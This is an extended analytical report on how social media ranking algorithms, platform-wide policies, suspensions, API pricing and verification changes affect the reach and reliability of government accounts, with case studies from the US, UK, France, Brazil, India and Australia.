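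The comparison also cannot prove that the algorithm disfavours governments. Efstratiou and colleagues point out that a ranked feed partly reflects what users reacted to before. If people scroll past the White House's posts, the software starts to leave them out. A press secretary might reasonably blame the posts rather than the platform, although people who ignore the White House on most days may still want to see its posts in an emergency.

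### An earlier experiment that found the opposite for politicians

*Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2022), a study by Twitter's own researchers and academics, found that ranking helped politicians. It used an experiment covering about two million users. When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a randomly chosen control group on the chronological feed. The study measured amplification, the extra exposure that posts get in a ranked feed compared with a chronological one. Elected legislators in seven countries were amplified overall, and in six of those countries the mainstream right gained more than the mainstream left.

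Efstratiou and colleagues suggest that the studies' results may differ because of their dates, their definitions of government accounts and the countries they covered. The definitions probably matter most. Legislators argue with opponents, which draws replies, while many government offices post announcements. Both studies could be right if ranking helps legislators' posts but hurts posts from ministries.

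The designs also measure different effects. Milli's pairs compare two feeds for the same person, who follows the same accounts in both. Huszár's users had spent years with one kind of feed, long enough for ranking to influence whom they followed. If a ranked feed introduces people to politicians they then follow, only the longer experiment would measure the resulting gain.

Huszár's study is much better evidence that ranking changes exposure, because Twitter assigned the feeds at random. But it concerns legislators, and it predates both Musk's purchase and the current algorithm. Neither study comes close to establishing how ranking affects the exposure of posts from a water company or a county sheriff.

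Other researchers have used sock puppets, which are automated accounts that pose as ordinary users. In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025) ran 120 of them on X around the 2024 US presidential election and collected almost ten million posts. Some followed left-leaning media and politicians, some followed right-leaning ones, some followed a balance of both, and some followed nobody. For the sock puppets that followed anyone, 56 to 62 per cent of the posts came from accounts they did not follow. If a user follows the city council, its posts therefore compete with those of every other account the user follows for less than half of the feed.

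The sock puppets that followed nobody saw a right-leaning feed. A new resident who joins X to keep up with local services may start with a similar feed, but real users soon change theirs by reacting to posts, which the sock puppets never did. Ye and colleagues did not track official accounts, but they cite two earlier audits that found fewer external links in ranked feeds. This makes the reduced visibility of posts with links the best-supported finding for a press office.

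Comparing ranked feeds with chronological ones may become harder in future audits. The social media scheduling company PostEverywhere reports that Grok has sorted X's "Following" tab since November 2025, although users can still choose chronological order. A resident who opens that tab may therefore not see the newest warning first.

### Whether ranking changes opinions and habits

Ranking could also affect democracy by changing what citizens believe and whom they choose to follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this with 4,965 active US users in the summer of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned them to the ranked or the chronological feed, paid them to use it for about seven weeks and then surveyed them.

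About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed. Among them, those who switched to the ranked feed ended up more conservative on several questions than those who stayed:

- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime.
- They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.
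- They were 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

The shift was 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. This is small for one person but could matter across millions of users. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not measurably change.

For the other participants, who had been using the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one changed none of these attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues think the difference comes from whom people follow. Participants who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists, and people keep seeing the accounts they follow after the algorithm is turned off. The researchers also acknowledge that people who had chosen a chronological feed may differ from everyone else in ways the survey missed, and may respond differently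 to the same posts.

If the researchers' explanation is right, a chronological option would undo only part of the harm to an institution that ranking had hidden. It would help the council reach its existing followers, but not the residents who never followed its account because they never came across it.

In a similar, earlier experiment during the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to move some Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. Their article in *Science* (2023) reports that these users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but that their attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. The experiment only switched ranking off, which had no effect on attitudes on X either, so the two studies don't contradict each other. For the same reason, the Meta result cannot show what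 ranking did to people when they first encountered it.

Gauthier and colleagues recorded what ranked and chronological feeds contained, though they did not set out to measure public institutions' exposure. A browser extension saved the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. News organisations supplied 27 per cent of posts in the chronological feeds but only 11 per cent in the ranked ones, where activists and entertainers had a larger share. The average post in the ranked feeds had 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feeds, and official posts about matters such as road closures rarely get even the lower number.

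Demoting news affects institutions indirectly, because many citizens hear official announcements from journalists. Even if a ministry's own posts are ranked as high as before, it can reach fewer people on X when the newspapers that report its decisions are ranked lower. X's algorithm may also demote the ministry's posts directly if it demotes news for its links or sober tone, since official posts share these features.

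However, posts from what the researchers call "official accounts" made up about 5 per cent of both feeds, and slightly more of the ranked one (p = 0.055). That label need not mean public institutions, so this is only weak counter-evidence. It is also compatible with the White House's losses, because a category can keep its share of posts while a few popular accounts replace many obscure ones. On this evidence, ranking plausibly reduces the reach of routine official notices, but nobody has shown this for ordinary agencies or councils.

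### Settings that change a whole platform

Companies also decide how to treat whole subjects, which can affect official posts more abruptly than any ranking weight. In February 2021 Facebook began testing a reduction in political content in the feeds of some users in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia, and soon afterwards in the United States. It exempted official government agencies and services, as well as Covid-19 information from health authorities, evidently because the reduction might otherwise have affected public information.

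In February 2024 Meta announced that Instagram and Threads would stop recommending political content from accounts users did not follow, unless they changed a setting. Meta described political content as including laws, elections and social topics. A notice about registering to vote could plausibly count, and the people who most need it may not follow the electoral office. Followers could still see such posts, so the change mainly made it harder for institutions to reach new readers.

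In January 2025, Meta reversed course and said it would bring political content back to Facebook, Instagram and Threads and personalise how much each user saw, beginning in the United States. Institutions that had lost reach under the old policy may have regained some, but so may the parties and activists who compete with them for attention. Without figures for official accounts before and after each change, outsiders cannot tell who benefited more.

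Some platform-wide rules come from the state. JOPR found that X's code includes a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that keeps certain posts out of recommendations to comply with Brazilian electoral law. X can evidently add an exception to its ranking when a law requires one.

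## Records of official accounts: who sees and reacts to them

Counts of likes, views and clicks on official accounts go back several years, so they can show long-term changes that short experiments miss. But the ranking, audience, politics and posts can all change at once over those years.

### US federal accounts under two presidents

Pew Research Center's *Federal agency X accounts are getting far more engagement* covers posts from 30 US government accounts on X during Joe Biden's last year as president and the first year of Donald Trump's second term. Among the 24 accounts with posts from both years, the median number of likes and reposts per post rose for all but two. The average of the 24 medians rose from 197 to 929.

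| Account | Biden's last year | First year of Trump's second term | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House | 2,112 | 8,614 | 4-fold |
| Homeland Security | 57 | 2,268 | 40-fold |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | 25 | 1,950 | 78-fold |
| Labor | 16 | 2,152 | 135-fold |
| Other 20 accounts, average | about 126 | about 366 | 3-fold |
| All 24 accounts, average | 197 | 929 | 5-fold |

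The row for the other 20 accounts comes from subtracting the four named ones from the total, assuming that Pew's average weights every account equally. Those four produced almost three-quarters of the total rise. Tripling is still a large gain for the less prominent agencies, but it is well below the headline figure.

Even the accounts that gained most draw reactions from very few people. Homeland Security had 2.9 million followers in February 2026, and its typical post drew fewer than one like or repost per thousand followers. Some of those reactions probably came from people who don't follow the account.

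At least four things could have caused the rise. X may have shown the posts to more people. The audience may have changed, as the administration's supporters followed its agencies and its opponents left the platform. The agencies also wrote differently, and their subject matter became more contentious, so a post about immigration arrests might have drawn a large response however it was worded. These causes also reinforce one another, because X ranks posts higher when it predicts they will get replies. Experiments can hold most of these factors constant by comparing two feeds at the same time, but Pew compared two different years.

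The hardest case to interpret is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk, X's owner, led in practice in early 2025. Its typical post drew almost 29,000 likes and reposts, more than three times as many as the White House's. This could be because Musk favoured a friendly account, or because millions of people were curious about, or furious with, a new body run by the world's richest man.

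The timing of the data collection does not explain the rise. Pew gathered all its counts in February 2026, when Biden-era posts had been collecting likes for more than a year and the newest Trump-era posts for only about three weeks. Comparing routine posts that hardly vary, such as monthly employment figures, across the two years would better test the remaining explanations. If likes on those posts rose as much as likes on the combative ones, style would be an unlikely cause.

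### Whether agencies write for the reward

The wording of the posts changed a great deal. The share of ICE posts containing "criminal" or "criminals" rose from 7 to 40 per cent, and the share containing "alien" or "aliens" rose from 0 to 43 per cent. At the Department of Energy, the share of posts containing "dominance" rose from 0 to 12 per cent. Across all the accounts, the share mentioning "president" rose from 6 to 16 per cent.

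This resembles the pattern expected from the argument about changed speech, since the language became more political while the reactions multiplied. But the language changed when the government did, and the simplest explanation is that new leaders wanted a new message. In *State Department will delete X posts from before Trump returned to office*, Bond and Fowler (2026) reported for the broadcaster NPR that a State Department spokesperson described the department's X accounts as "one of our most powerful tools" for promoting the president's goals. Some of the new vocabulary also follows from policy, because an agency that makes more arrests will write about more arrests. Policy does not so easily explain why 7 per cent of the Labor Department's posts now mention patriots, when none did before. Word counts also fail to capture the worst of the change. Bond and Fowler describe posts from Homeland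 Security, Labor and other agencies that contained white supremacist rhetoric and allusions to the QAnon conspiracy theory.

Getting more reactions may still help to keep the new style in place. A press office whose typical post has gone from 16 reactions to more than 2,000 has little reason to return to its old style. Pew's comparison of yearly totals cannot test this. Researchers would have to follow an account week by week and check whether its staff use a phrase more often after a post containing it does well.

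British officials work under a milder version of the same incentive. An opinion piece on ConservativeHome, a website for supporters of the Conservative Party, argues that departments judge their digital teams mostly by reach. It describes an education ministry video about free school breakfasts that drew millions more views than the ministry's average. Negative posts about the policy rose by nearly 900 per cent after its release. The piece concludes that views are the wrong target. That may be right, but the increase in negative posts is weaker evidence than it looks, because publicity for any policy produces more posts of every kind. The share of posts that were negative would be more useful.

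### How much of the public a British department reaches

British departments have large followings on X but get few reactions. In January 2026, The New World's *Why is the government still using X?* reported that the environment department, Defra, had 173,000 followers and that the most popular of its last ten posts had 66 likes. The Foreign Office, with a million followers, got 615 likes for a Christmas message, and several replies were abusive. *Critical Analysis of Government Communication X Twitter* also found low engagement with government accounts in Portugal.

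Views are a closer measure of reach than likes, and dividing a post's views by the population gives the maximum share of the public it could have reached. The UK's online population aged 15 and over is 52.6 million, according to *UK Online Market Overview Dec 2025* (2025) by UKOM, the body that oversees British audience measurement. The table also includes the most-viewed X and Facebook posts of 2025 from GOV.UK, the central government website, as listed in Government Digital Service's *How people used GOV.UK in 2025* (2026).

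| Post | Views | Views per 100 followers | Most it could have reached of the UK online population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defra, best of ten, on X | 17,000 | 10 | 0.03% |
| Foreign Office, Christmas message, on X | 39,000 | 4 | 0.07% |
| GOV.UK, minimum wage change, on X | 2.3 million | not given | 4.4% |
| GOV.UK, reminder of an emergency alert test, on Facebook | 1.9 million | not given | 3.6% |

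The true shares are lower, since one person can view a post several times and some viewers, especially of the Foreign Office's posts, live abroad. All the 2025 posts from GOV.UK's five social media channels drew about 34 million views, or two views for every three people online. This is not the government's total, because individual departments also run their own accounts.

Official posts can succeed even when only a small share of people see them. Defra's posts may matter mainly to farmers and anglers, and a reporter who sees one can pass it on to many more readers. The New World opposes the government's use of X and chose posts from around Christmas, so its examples may be unusually weak.

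Its stronger evidence comes from the research firm Ipsos, which found that for every minute people in Britain spend on X, they spend 35 on YouTube, 35 on Facebook, 11 on Instagram and seven on TikTok. The *Online Nation Report 2025* (2025), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, gives daily averages of 51 minutes for YouTube and 42 for Facebook and Messenger. Together, these figures imply an average of between one and one and a half minutes a day on X across the online population. Ofcom also found that 39 per cent of online adults used X in May 2025, down from 45 per cent a year earlier, and that 60 per cent of its visitors were men. A notice posted only on X therefore could not have directly reached about three in five online adults, and would have missed more women than men.

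People also use X for news less than some officials think. A minister told Parliament in January 2026 that 10.8 million families used it as their main news source, but Ofcom had found that only about 14 per cent of people used it for news at all. MediaCat's *UK adults spend 61 minutes per day consuming news* reported that 30 per cent used Facebook for news in the same survey.

GOV.UK's posts on X drew 19.8 million views in 2025, according to its own figures, which complicates the case against X. Its posts on Facebook drew 9 million, less than half as many, although the public spends far more time there. The two companies may count views differently, X's users may care more about policy, or the government may simply post more on X. Whatever the reason, time spent on a platform is a poor guide to how many people an institution reaches there. An official account's following can also differ widely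 between platforms. Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's has about 750,000 followers on X and 2.7 million on Instagram, according to CJR's *How Politicians and the Press Battle for Eyeballs* (2026).

#### Clicks from government websites

Traffic also flows from official websites to X. Between January 2025 and January 2026, people clicked through from gov.uk pages to X at least 34,000 times, with monthly totals ranging from 716 to 5,642. The campaign group Foxglove obtained these figures through freedom of information requests, and they appeared in The Lead's *Government websites funnel tens of thousands to X*.

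The count of clicks from GOV.UK to X is incomplete, because it covers only the central gov.uk domain and other government sites keep their own statistics. The Lead treats it as evidence of a pipeline to a platform that ministers themselves condemn. It is fair to call this politically embarrassing, but the traffic is tiny. GOV.UK had a billion visits in 2025, and only about one in 30,000 led to X. The clicks show that the government lends X some authority and sends it a few readers, but they don't measure dependence on X, because everyone who clicked had already reached an official website.

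The government told The Lead that it continuously reviews its channels. But in 2025 a minister said the last formal assessment of X was in April 2023, according to an earlier New World article. None of these records show how many people would not get the information without the platform, a number that an up-to-date assessment could have included.

Suppose a council's Facebook post reaches 20,000 residents in time, and 18,000 of them also get the news by text message. The council depends on Facebook to reach the other 2,000. If the text messages reached only 5,000 of them, it would depend on Facebook for 15,000, although the post's views and likes would be the same. A council can therefore depend little on Facebook even when its posts get high engagement. It can also depend on Facebook a good deal when engagement is low, if the few readers have no other source. Surveys that ask people how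 they first heard the news, like the one in Khuekkhak, come closer to measuring this dependence than any platform count.

### Agencies that put X first

An institution's dependence on a platform is easier to see when the institution stops using its other channels. Two US agencies appeared to do this in early 2025, but both denied it.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents. On 1 February 2025, days after fatal air crashes in Washington and Philadelphia, it told reporters that it would post all updates on its X account and would "not be distributing information via email" (The Desk, *NTSB forces reporters to get plane crash updates on X*, 2025). After criticism, the agency said that its policy had not changed, that it had always announced briefings on Twitter and that it could not answer every email (Mediaite, *NTSB Defends Move to Elon Musk's X Following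 Backlash*).

The denial is partly right. NTSB's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (2024), written under Biden, already called X the "best and quickest way" to follow the agency, but it also gave an email address and a telephone number. The refusal to send updates by email was new. X did not remain the only channel for long, because on 13 February the agency used its own website to announce a briefing (NTSB's *Feb. 14 media briefing on mid-air collision near DCA* (2025)). The Desk asked for the internal messages behind the decision, and the agency replied that it could find none (The Desk's *NTSB claims no records of shifting media policy* (2025)). Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the refusal reflected a new policy or an overwhelmed press office.

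The case of the Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits to about 70 million people, affected the public more directly. On 10 April 2025 Linda Kerr-Davis, one of its regional commissioners, told staff that the agency would replace press releases and its "Dear Colleague" letters with posts on X to communicate with the press and the public. "This will become our communication mechanism," she said, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site quoting Federal News Network. A White House spokeswoman called the reporting misleading. The agency also denied it on X (Times of Ahmedabad's *Social Security Says On X It's Not Switching All Communications To X* (2025)).

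The agency's press page gives some support to both accounts. In June 2025, when the newest entry was the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Board of Trustees* (2025), the page showed no releases dated between 27 March and 12 April. Releases had been almost daily for the month before that gap. During the gap, the agency announced on X that it was retreating from planned limits on telephone services. It issued the press release confirming that people could make every type of claim by phone three days later, on 12 April, two days before the rules took effect. The March release linked to an inactive X account, according to The Hill's *Social Security 'will be using X to communicate' moving forward*.

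Regular releases then resumed. In November 2026 the Social Security Administration's *Communications Corner* listed new press releases, blog posts and letters to advocates, and the agency also sends news releases by email. Either Kerr-Davis misdescribed the plan or the agency dropped it once it became public. There was still a gap of about two weeks, during which a pensioner without an X account could have learned of an important change later than one with an account.

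Critics saw a conflict of interest because Musk owned X while directing cuts across the federal government. Martin O'Malley, who had run the SSA under Biden, accused the administration of serving Musk at the public's expense. There is no evidence in the sources that Musk ordered either agency to favour X, but moving official news to an adviser's company gives people reason to suspect it.

Few elected officials seem to use one platform exclusively. The Tow Center, a research centre at Columbia University, checked the official homepages of all US governors, senators and representatives for CJR. Most listed mainstream platforms, including X, and more than two-thirds of Democrats in Congress also listed Bluesky. However, these accounts belong to office-holders, not institutions, and a homepage link does not show where news appears first.

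### Who can read old posts

Official posts are also public records, and citizens need them to check what a government said before it changed position. In February 2026 the US State Department began removing every post made before 20 January 2025 from its active X accounts. The order covered the main account and those of embassies, ambassadors and bureaus, and it included posts from the Obama, Biden and first Trump administrations. The department said it would keep the posts in an internal archive. An employee told Bond and Fowler that the public would have to file a Freedom of Information Act request to see them.

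The department said it wanted to "limit confusion" about current policy and "speak with one voice". Someone may share an old travel notice as if it were new, but a label or a separate archive account would deal with that. The White House already moves a departing president's @POTUS posts to a public archive account such as @POTUS44. In New York City, people could still read the previous mayor's posts in the city's public archive after Mayor Zohran Mamdani's staff began deleting them from the mayor's account.

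A request under the Act is a poor substitute for either. Orna Blum, a retired US diplomat, called the process slow, discretionary and prone to redaction. Requesters also have to know roughly what to ask for, while anyone reading a public timeline can come across a statement by accident. Blum added that the posts were often the only public record of whom American diplomats had met, and when.

Other agencies have removed their older posts with less publicity. Pew found that Customs and Border Protection, the Justice Department, the US Trade Representative and the Department of Defense had done so, which prevented it from comparing those four accounts' recent posts with their earlier ones. It had the State Department's posts only because it collected them shortly before they were removed. Such deletions make it harder to study how official speech has changed.

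Volunteers have saved part of the record. Lockdown Systems' *Preserving the US State Department's Data* (2026) presents a public archive of about 30,000 posts from @StateDept, dating from 2008 to January 2025. The director of the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores copies of web pages, told Axios that the service had supported more than 1,000 news stories about deleted government pages in a year (*Inside the Internet Archive's race to save federal webpages*, 2026). He said his team cannot check every change and saves as much as it can.

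The government, not the platform, was responsible for these deletions, and it has also removed a lot of material from its own websites, including the CIA's World Factbook. But platform dependence makes the loss harder to repair, because the company decides whether outsiders may make copies. The EFF, a digital rights group, reports that X seems to block archivists' tools. When an institution publishes the same notice on an open website, a library can copy it without the company's permission.

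Internal archives depend on the laws that require them. The State Department says it will follow the Federal Records Act. White House records fall under a separate law, the Presidential Records Act, and in spring 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that the president may disregard it. *AHA v. Trump* (2026), a complaint the American Historical Association filed days later, challenges that advice in court. If the advice stands, a future White House could delete its posts from X without having to keep a copy.

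## Case reports: when official accounts lose access or visibility

Yearly totals of likes and views don't show the days on which an account stops working properly. The main evidence of those days comes from news reports, court cases and leaked documents, which describe four kinds of loss.

| Kind of loss | What stops | What the institution can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension: the platform closes the account, for a time or for good | All posting from the account | Open a new account, without its followers |
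| Visibility restriction: the account stays open, but the platform limits how widely people see or find its posts | Part of the audience | Post as usual, perhaps without noticing anything wrong |
| Loss of technical access: the platform limits its API, the interface through which software posts to it or reads from it | Automatic alerts | Post by hand, more slowly |
| Loss of verified identity: the platform withdraws a badge or changes what it means | Readers' quickest way to tell a real account from a fake | Post as usual and deny the fakes |

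Software faults, mistaken moderation and new prices can all cause official accounts to lose access or visibility. A commercial or regulatory dispute between a company and a government can do the same, and may affect many official pages at once.

### Suspension

Bitche is a town of about 5,000 people in north-eastern France whose name resembles an English insult. On 19 March 2021 Facebook took down the town's official page, Ville de Bitche. The mayor, Benoît Kieffer, said the town hall appealed through Facebook's online form without success. The town opened a substitute page, Mairie 57230, named after its postcode, but residents had to find it. Facebook restored the original page on 13 April, after the international press had reported the story, and blamed a mistake by its automated systems.

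The town was without its page for 25 days, during which France extended a lockdown to the whole country. It is not known how many residents missed an announcement. Facebook's explanation is easy to believe, since nobody there had a motive to silence Bitche. The delay is more troubling than the mistake, because any employee could have corrected the mistake quickly by checking a map. The neighbouring commune of Rohrbach-lès-Bitche shortened its own name on Facebook to avoid the same problem.

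On 8 January 2021, two days after Donald Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol, Twitter permanently suspended his personal account, @realDonaldTrump, which had more than 88 million followers, citing the risk of further incitement to violence. Facebook had already blocked him. Twitter left the two institutional accounts, @POTUS and @WhiteHouse, open. When Trump posted from @POTUS that evening, Twitter deleted the posts but kept the account for Joe Biden to take over on 20 January. The presidency therefore kept its account, but the company decided what the sitting president could say on it.

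In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that Trump used his personal account, @realDonaldTrump, for government business and so could not block his critics there. The Supreme Court set the ruling aside in 2021, after he had left office. When Twitter suspended the account in January 2021, people who followed only that account lost a source of official statements, including some that he had made nowhere else.

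Trump's routes of appeal depended largely on the companies. Facebook referred its decision to block him to the Oversight Board, which it had created and funded. In May 2021 the board upheld the block but objected that it had no end date. Facebook then limited it to two years and let him back in early 2023. Twitter reinstated him in November 2022, after Elon Musk had bought the company and polled its users. Although many people thought the suspension justified in an emergency, Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, called it problematic through her spokesman, who said that legislators, not company managers, should set the limits of free speech. Twitter's reversal supports her objection, since the new owner reached the opposite decision under the same laws.

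In June 2026 Meta wrongly suspended a large number of accounts in Taiwan. The Ministry of Digital Affairs said on 17 June that the company had promised to "proactively identify and restore" them, and that nearly 90 per cent were back by 4 p.m. that day, according to Focus Taiwan's *90 percent of suspended social media accounts restored* (2026). It is not established that any of the accounts belonged to public institutions, so the episode shows how Meta's systems can fail but is not evidence of harm to official communication. Unusually, a ministry took up the matter with the company on behalf of everyone affected.

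### Visibility restriction: Lula's accounts in October 2026

An institution may not notice that a platform is showing its posts to fewer people, though it would notice a closed account. The best-documented dispute about reduced visibility concerns Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who ran for re-election in October 2026. He trailed Senator Flávio Bolsonaro in the first round and faced him in a runoff on 25 October.

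On 10 October Lula's campaign complained about Meta to Brazil's top electoral court and its data protection agency. The campaign said the problems dated back to December 2025 and included advertising account failures, interrupted view counts and limits on paying to promote posts, according to Panamerican Dispatch's *Meta Acknowledges the Reduced Reach of Lula's Profiles* (2026), an article critical of Meta. Reuters' *Meta employees said Lula's accounts were hindered during Brazil election, Folha reports* (2026) adds that Lula's party said some posts had no share button and others had no sound or played too fast.

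The campaign also said that 1.3 million people had missed its advertisements, according to *Meta Messages Admit Lula Account Curbs* (Morales, 2026). The party calculated that Bolsonaro's page drew about three times as much engagement as Lula's despite having 17 per cent fewer followers. That comparison is weak evidence of a restriction, because a challenger who has just beaten expectations would probably draw more reactions even if the feed treated both pages equally.

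#### The leaked records and Meta's explanations

Better evidence came from inside the company. On 16 October the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo reported on internal messages in which Meta employees acknowledged that restrictions had hurt Lula's Instagram accounts and that the platform had recommended Bolsonaro's profile and WhatsApp channel. A week later, *Novos documentos internos da Meta registram falhas no perfil de Lula* (Dias, 2026) described further records listing at least six high-priority faults still open on 19 October.

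Meta issued its own statement on 16 October, which Savarese (2026) summarised for the Associated Press in *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil*. In the table, the search, video and comment faults come from the leaked records, and the explanations of the other faults come from Meta's statement.

| Fault | Explanation | Duration or outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for "Lula" did not bring up his profile properly | A rule required at least five matching characters, and his name has four | Identified between 6 and 10 October; an employee reported it again on 20 October |
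| Lula's videos shrank to six seconds when users shared them to Stories | No conclusive explanation | Logged on 16 October; gone when journalists tested it later |
| Comments on Lula's posts did not appear properly | Faults in the ordering of comments and in pinned comments; a "custom filter" remained unexplained | Staff mitigated the two known faults between 15 and 19 October |
| View counts froze on Instagram's short videos | A fault in more than 100 countries, which Meta said did not affect distribution | Early October |
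| Campaigns could not turn existing Instagram posts into advertisements | A fault in one advertising tool | One day |
| Meta AI, the company's chatbot, refused some users images of Lula but still made images of Bolsonaro | A loophole involving first names combined with candidates' electoral numbers | The difference lasted another day |
| Instagram and WhatsApp recommended Bolsonaro's channels | Meta's statement did not address this | The electoral court had ruled such recommendations illegal |

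Meta denied any political bias, telling the court that its systems do not distribute content by ideology and that the court could audit them. *Meta Admits Lula Glitches, Denies Bias* (Morales, 2026) reports that Meta also said about 70 per cent of the measures on Lula's accounts followed court orders. If so, Brazilian courts ordered most of the restrictions, though Meta would still need to justify the rest.

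The records show that several faults were real and that staff knew about them, but they contain no order to harm Lula. Dias reports that the faults in search, shared videos and comments affected Lula's account but not Bolsonaro's, and that employees knew such differences broke electoral law. But some of the causes look mundane. As Dias points out, an account's own managers can set a custom filter to hide comments, so a filter's presence alone does not prove that Meta interfered.

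The search fault has drawn the most suspicion. Paul Walsh, an online security consultant whom Dias quotes, finds it absurd that a company able to target buyers of a particular running shoe could not find the president by name. But a badly written rule about name length is the kind of mistake large companies make. Outsiders could test the explanation by checking whether other candidates with names of four letters or fewer also disappeared from search. The fault's return on 20 October is harder to excuse, because Meta had known about it for at least ten days.

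Meta also told the Brazilian technology site Tecmundo that it does not recommend candidates' accounts in search, to comply with electoral rules. That would explain why both men's profiles might be missing, but not why searches for Bolsonaro worked and searches for Lula did not when Dias's newsletter ran its own test.

#### The court's response

The electoral court acted much faster than courts usually do. On the day of the complaint, Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze gave Meta 48 hours to say whether it had limited the distribution of Lula's posts, excluded him from recommendations or blocked content by region. According to *TSE manda Meta esclarecer restrições a postagens da campanha de Lula* (Richter, 2026), he noted that the events had taken place in an environment that only Meta controlled. On 15 October the court ordered Meta not to limit either candidate's reach without justification and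 told it that its chatbot must not favour either man.

Two days before the vote, Agência Brasil's *TSE dá 24h para que Meta e X expliquem envio de material* (2026) reported that Brazil's electoral court had issued a further order, giving Meta and X 24 hours to explain how they were sending out political material. A judge had also ordered a human review of a video that Instagram had removed.

On 10 November the court fined Meta 7.5 million reais, about $1.3 million, according to ABC News' *Brazil fines Facebook $1.3M for failing to comply with court orders* (2026). The fine was 500,000 reais a day for three days and 1 million a day for six, ending on the day of the runoff. Meta had ignored some orders and followed others late or only in part, and the court had found some of its data difficult to verify. The justices unanimously agreed with Bellizze that there was so far no evidence of an attempt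 to influence the result, because such a finding would need "compelling evidence of intent" and full proceedings.

By 14 November Meta faced 11 actions at the court over the presidential election, including over suspected algorithmic interference and false content, according to Imirante's *Meta é alvo de 11 ações no TSE sobre eleições presidenciais* (2026). Lula won the runoff by more than 4.4 million votes, but he might have won by more without the faults. The outcry may also have helped him by rousing his supporters, some of whom protested outside Meta's offices in São Paulo.

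The restricted account belonged to a president who was also a candidate, and the complaint came from his campaign. Brazilian law bars most government publicity in the three months before an election, so ministries had less to post. We can therefore learn little from the faults about how Instagram treats a health department, but more about remedies. Lula had lawyers, national press coverage, leaks from inside the company and a court that could impose daily fines, yet five days before the vote Meta's own employees were still reporting faults that affected him. A town council with the same search problem would have only the online form that failed Bitche.

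### Loss of technical access

Many agencies use software that detects a new tornado warning or a stalled train and automatically posts an alert through the platform's API. In February 2023 Twitter announced that it would end free access to its API. At the end of March it introduced new terms, which let free users post up to 1,500 times a month and required those who needed more to pay.

An allowance of about 50 posts a day is plenty for a ministry, but a weather office can use it up during one outbreak of storms. In mid-April several accounts of the US National Weather Service told followers that they could no longer post every warning automatically. The agency said that forecasters would need minutes to prepare each warning by hand, when seconds could matter. Weather radio and phone alerts kept working, so the limit affected only people who relied on those accounts.

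New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the city's subway and buses, lost access to Twitter's API twice within two weeks. According to press reports, it faced a bill of as much as $50,000 a month for access. On 27 April it stopped posting service alerts on Twitter, saying that it could no longer rely on the platform and that it did not pay technology companies to publish service information. It directed passengers to its website, apps, and email and text alerts. On 2 May Twitter announced that verified government and publicly owned services could post weather, transport and emergency alerts through the API for free. The MTA resumed its alerts on 4 May.

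Twitter wanted revenue from software developers, and its first set of prices treated a weather office like any other heavy user. Such pricing could reduce tornado warnings on the platform even if nobody at the company wanted that. Twitter made an exception only after agencies had complained in public and one of the largest transit systems in the world had left. Smaller agencies benefited from the exception but could not have won it alone. The exception is company policy, so Twitter can withdraw it.

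The MTA's week away from Twitter was close to a natural experiment on platform dependence, but no one surveyed passengers before and after it. The authority could still publish through its other channels, but we don't know how many people waited for a cancelled train because they had checked only Twitter.

### Loss of verified identity

Twitter began removing its old verification badges on 20 April 2023. Early the next morning, a fake notice announced the closure of Lake Shore Drive in Chicago. According to GovTech, it presented the closure as part of the mayor's "decarbonization plan". That detail made the post more plausible to anyone already suspicious of such plans. City staff quickly corrected it, but there is no count of how many people who saw the fake also saw the correction.

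The timing suggests but does not prove that the change in badges helped the post mislead people. Fake government accounts existed before 2023, and some people would have believed the post without checking for a badge. Even if all 158,000 known viewers had lived in Chicago, they would have made up about 6 per cent of its population. The city kept access to its own account, but readers became less able to recognise it, and better posting could not have fixed that.

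A fake account can also build trust slowly. On 13 July 2026 India's foreign ministry warned the public about @MEABharat, an X account with more than 19,000 followers and no connection to the ministry. The account had been reposting genuine messages from ministries, the prime minister's office and the president, according to IANS's *MEA advices caution after fake account impersonating ministry misleads public* (2026). Such reposts do little harm by themselves, but they make the account look official, so followers may believe whatever it posts next.

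The ministry issued its warning on X, through its own fact-checking account. The warning reached people on the same platform as the fake account, but they still had to decide which of the two accounts to believe. A month earlier, the ministry had handled fake advertisements for a pilgrimage to Mount Kailash more effectively by naming one website as the only genuine place to apply. Readers can check a government web address without relying on a platform's badge. IANS does not report what X did about @MEABharat or how long the account had been running.

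Confusion about identity can also lead to false reports of a suspension. Posts on Facebook claimed that Elon Musk had shut down the British government's X account after it threatened people with arrest for their posts. They included a screenshot of a suspended account called @ukgov. *No, the UK Government's X account hasn't been suspended*, by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, explained that the government's real account is @GOVUK, which was still open. One of the Facebook pages described its post as a parody. Similar false claims had circulated in 2024.

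### Disputes between companies and governments

On 18 February 2021 Facebook stopped Australians from seeing or sharing news, in protest at a bill that would make platforms pay publishers. The block also emptied the pages of organisations that publish no journalism, including the national weather bureau, several state health departments and Western Australia's fire and emergency service. Australia was days away from starting its Covid vaccinations. Facebook said it had applied a broad definition of news because the bill's definition was vague, and that it would restore pages it had blocked by mistake. Most official pages were back within about a day. News returned the following week, after the government agreed to amend the bill.

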